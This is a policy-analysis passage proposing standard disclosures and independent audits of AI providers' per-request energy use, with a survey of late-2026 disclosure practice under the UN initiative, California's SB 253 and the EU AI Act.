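Google's method could serve as a common standard for the measurement, but the published results should contain more than one median. For each main model, every three months, a provider should release:

- the mean energy per request, split into accelerators, hosts, idle machines and overhead, with a list of what it leaves out
- the median and the 90th and 99th percentiles, with the rule for dividing a machine's energy between the requests in a batch
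- the average number of new input, cached input, reasoning and visible output tokens per request
- the same figures separately for ordinary chat, long reasoning, long documents, agents and images
- the dates covered and any change of model or hardware in that time
- emissions with and without purchased clean power, and water with and without the share used to generate electricity
- the energy used for training, as a separate total.

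The listed figures don't reveal the weights, the architecture or anyone's prompts. The provider can keep its total traffic and batch sizes private, because the listed figures are averages. Publishing them a few months late would make them less useful to rivals who want to estimate the provider's costs, and would do little harm to research.

### Checking the figures without seeing trade secrets

A provider could make its service look efficient by recording less power than it uses, attributing some of its machines to another product, or counting too many requests. An independent auditor can check all three under a confidentiality agreement and publish only whether the figures are correct to within, say, 5%.

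For the power readings, the provider would first publish a hash of its hourly records so that any later change could be detected. The auditor would then pick 300 machine-hours at random and compare their records with the original meter logs. If 1% of all the records were wrong, a sample of 300 would contain no errors only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). So if all 300 match, the auditor can be 95% confident that less than 1% of the records are wrong.

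The second check is whether the energy that the provider assigns to all its models, training runs and other work in a building adds up to the amount on the building's electricity bill. If the provider leaves the energy used by Gemini's idle machines out of Gemini's total, it has to assign that energy to something else, and the auditor can ask why. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their capacity, so the companies they rent from would have to take part.

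The request count matters just as much, because doubling it halves the energy per request. A provider might count each internal call to a routing model as a request, or include its own automated tests. The auditor can compare the count with billing records and her own test requests. If the provider won't let her see the records, the calculation could run in a secure enclave.

Outside checks may also change how companies behave. MIT researchers found that companies that had their emissions figures independently checked cut emissions by 7.5% a year, according to Brookings' *As energy demands for AI increase, so should company transparency* (2025). But companies that already planned to cut emissions may be more willing to have their figures checked, so the checks may not have caused the whole reduction.

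### What companies disclose in late 2026

On 23 June 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres launched the AI Environmental Transparency Initiative. It asks major AI companies to disclose the carbon, water and land footprints of their systems and to power all data centres with renewable energy by 2030, according to UN University's *UN Secretary-General launches AI Environmental Transparency Initiative* (2026). The initiative is voluntary, according to E&E News' *UN chief urges AI industry to quit fossil fuels*. A company could comply fully without publishing the energy used per request.

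The large cloud companies publish environmental reports, but Axios found in July that these follow no common standard. Microsoft had begun to give power and water figures for individual sites, while Amazon didn't state how much electricity it uses. Amazon's chief sustainability officer, Kara Hurst, told Axios that the company would like a single standard. Eric Masanet, who studies data-centre energy at the University of California, Santa Barbara, said in Marketplace's *How much is AI contributing to climate change?* (2026) that most or all of the reports don't list AI separately from everything else that data centres do.

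OpenAI and Anthropic disclose less. *AI giants are quiet on climate in sign of post-ESG Wall Street* (Raimonde and Maxwell, 2026) reports that, as of August, neither had published its emissions or a sustainability report. OpenAI has given one other relevant number, its data-centre capacity, which reached about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, according to *OpenAI reveals its data center capacity tripled to 1.9GW in 2025* (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

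Capacity is the power that the sites can supply, so it doesn't show how much they used. Oviedo and colleagues cite 2.5 billion ChatGPT queries per day in July 2025. At Altman's figure of 0.34 Wh each, these would need 35 megawatts on average, about 2% of the 1.9 gigawatts of capacity. The two figures don't account for the rest, which could reflect training, other products, spare machines, sites that opened late in the year, or energy that the 0.34 Wh leaves out.

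A California law, SB 253, was supposed to fill part of this gap. It required companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in revenue to report their direct emissions (Scope 1) and those from the energy they buy (Scope 2) in the second week of November 2026. Hours before the deadline, a federal appeals court let these reports go ahead but stopped the state from enforcing the supply-chain reports (Scope 3) due in 2027 (Mirza, 2026, *What's next for California's climate laws following an appeals court split decision*; Marketplace).

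The ruling matters more for AI developers than for most companies. Raimonde and Maxwell had pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic could classify emissions from rented data centres as Scope 3. If the companies do this and the ruling stands, the law won't require them to report most of their emissions. Even a complete report would give tonnes of carbon dioxide for the whole company, and nobody could work out one model's energy use from that total. EU rules on corporate sustainability would require the two companies to report all their emissions by 2029, but the EU has already narrowed and postponed those rules.

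Annex XI of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document each model's known or estimated energy consumption. A provider that doesn't know the figure may estimate it from the computing resources it used. Only the European Commission's AI Office and national authorities can request this documentation.

Even the regulator may not be able to tell from the documentation how efficient a model is. On the form in the EU's Code of Practice, providers report training energy in megawatt-hours. For everyday use, they report only how much computation a benchmark task takes, not the power, idle time and overhead that Google measured.
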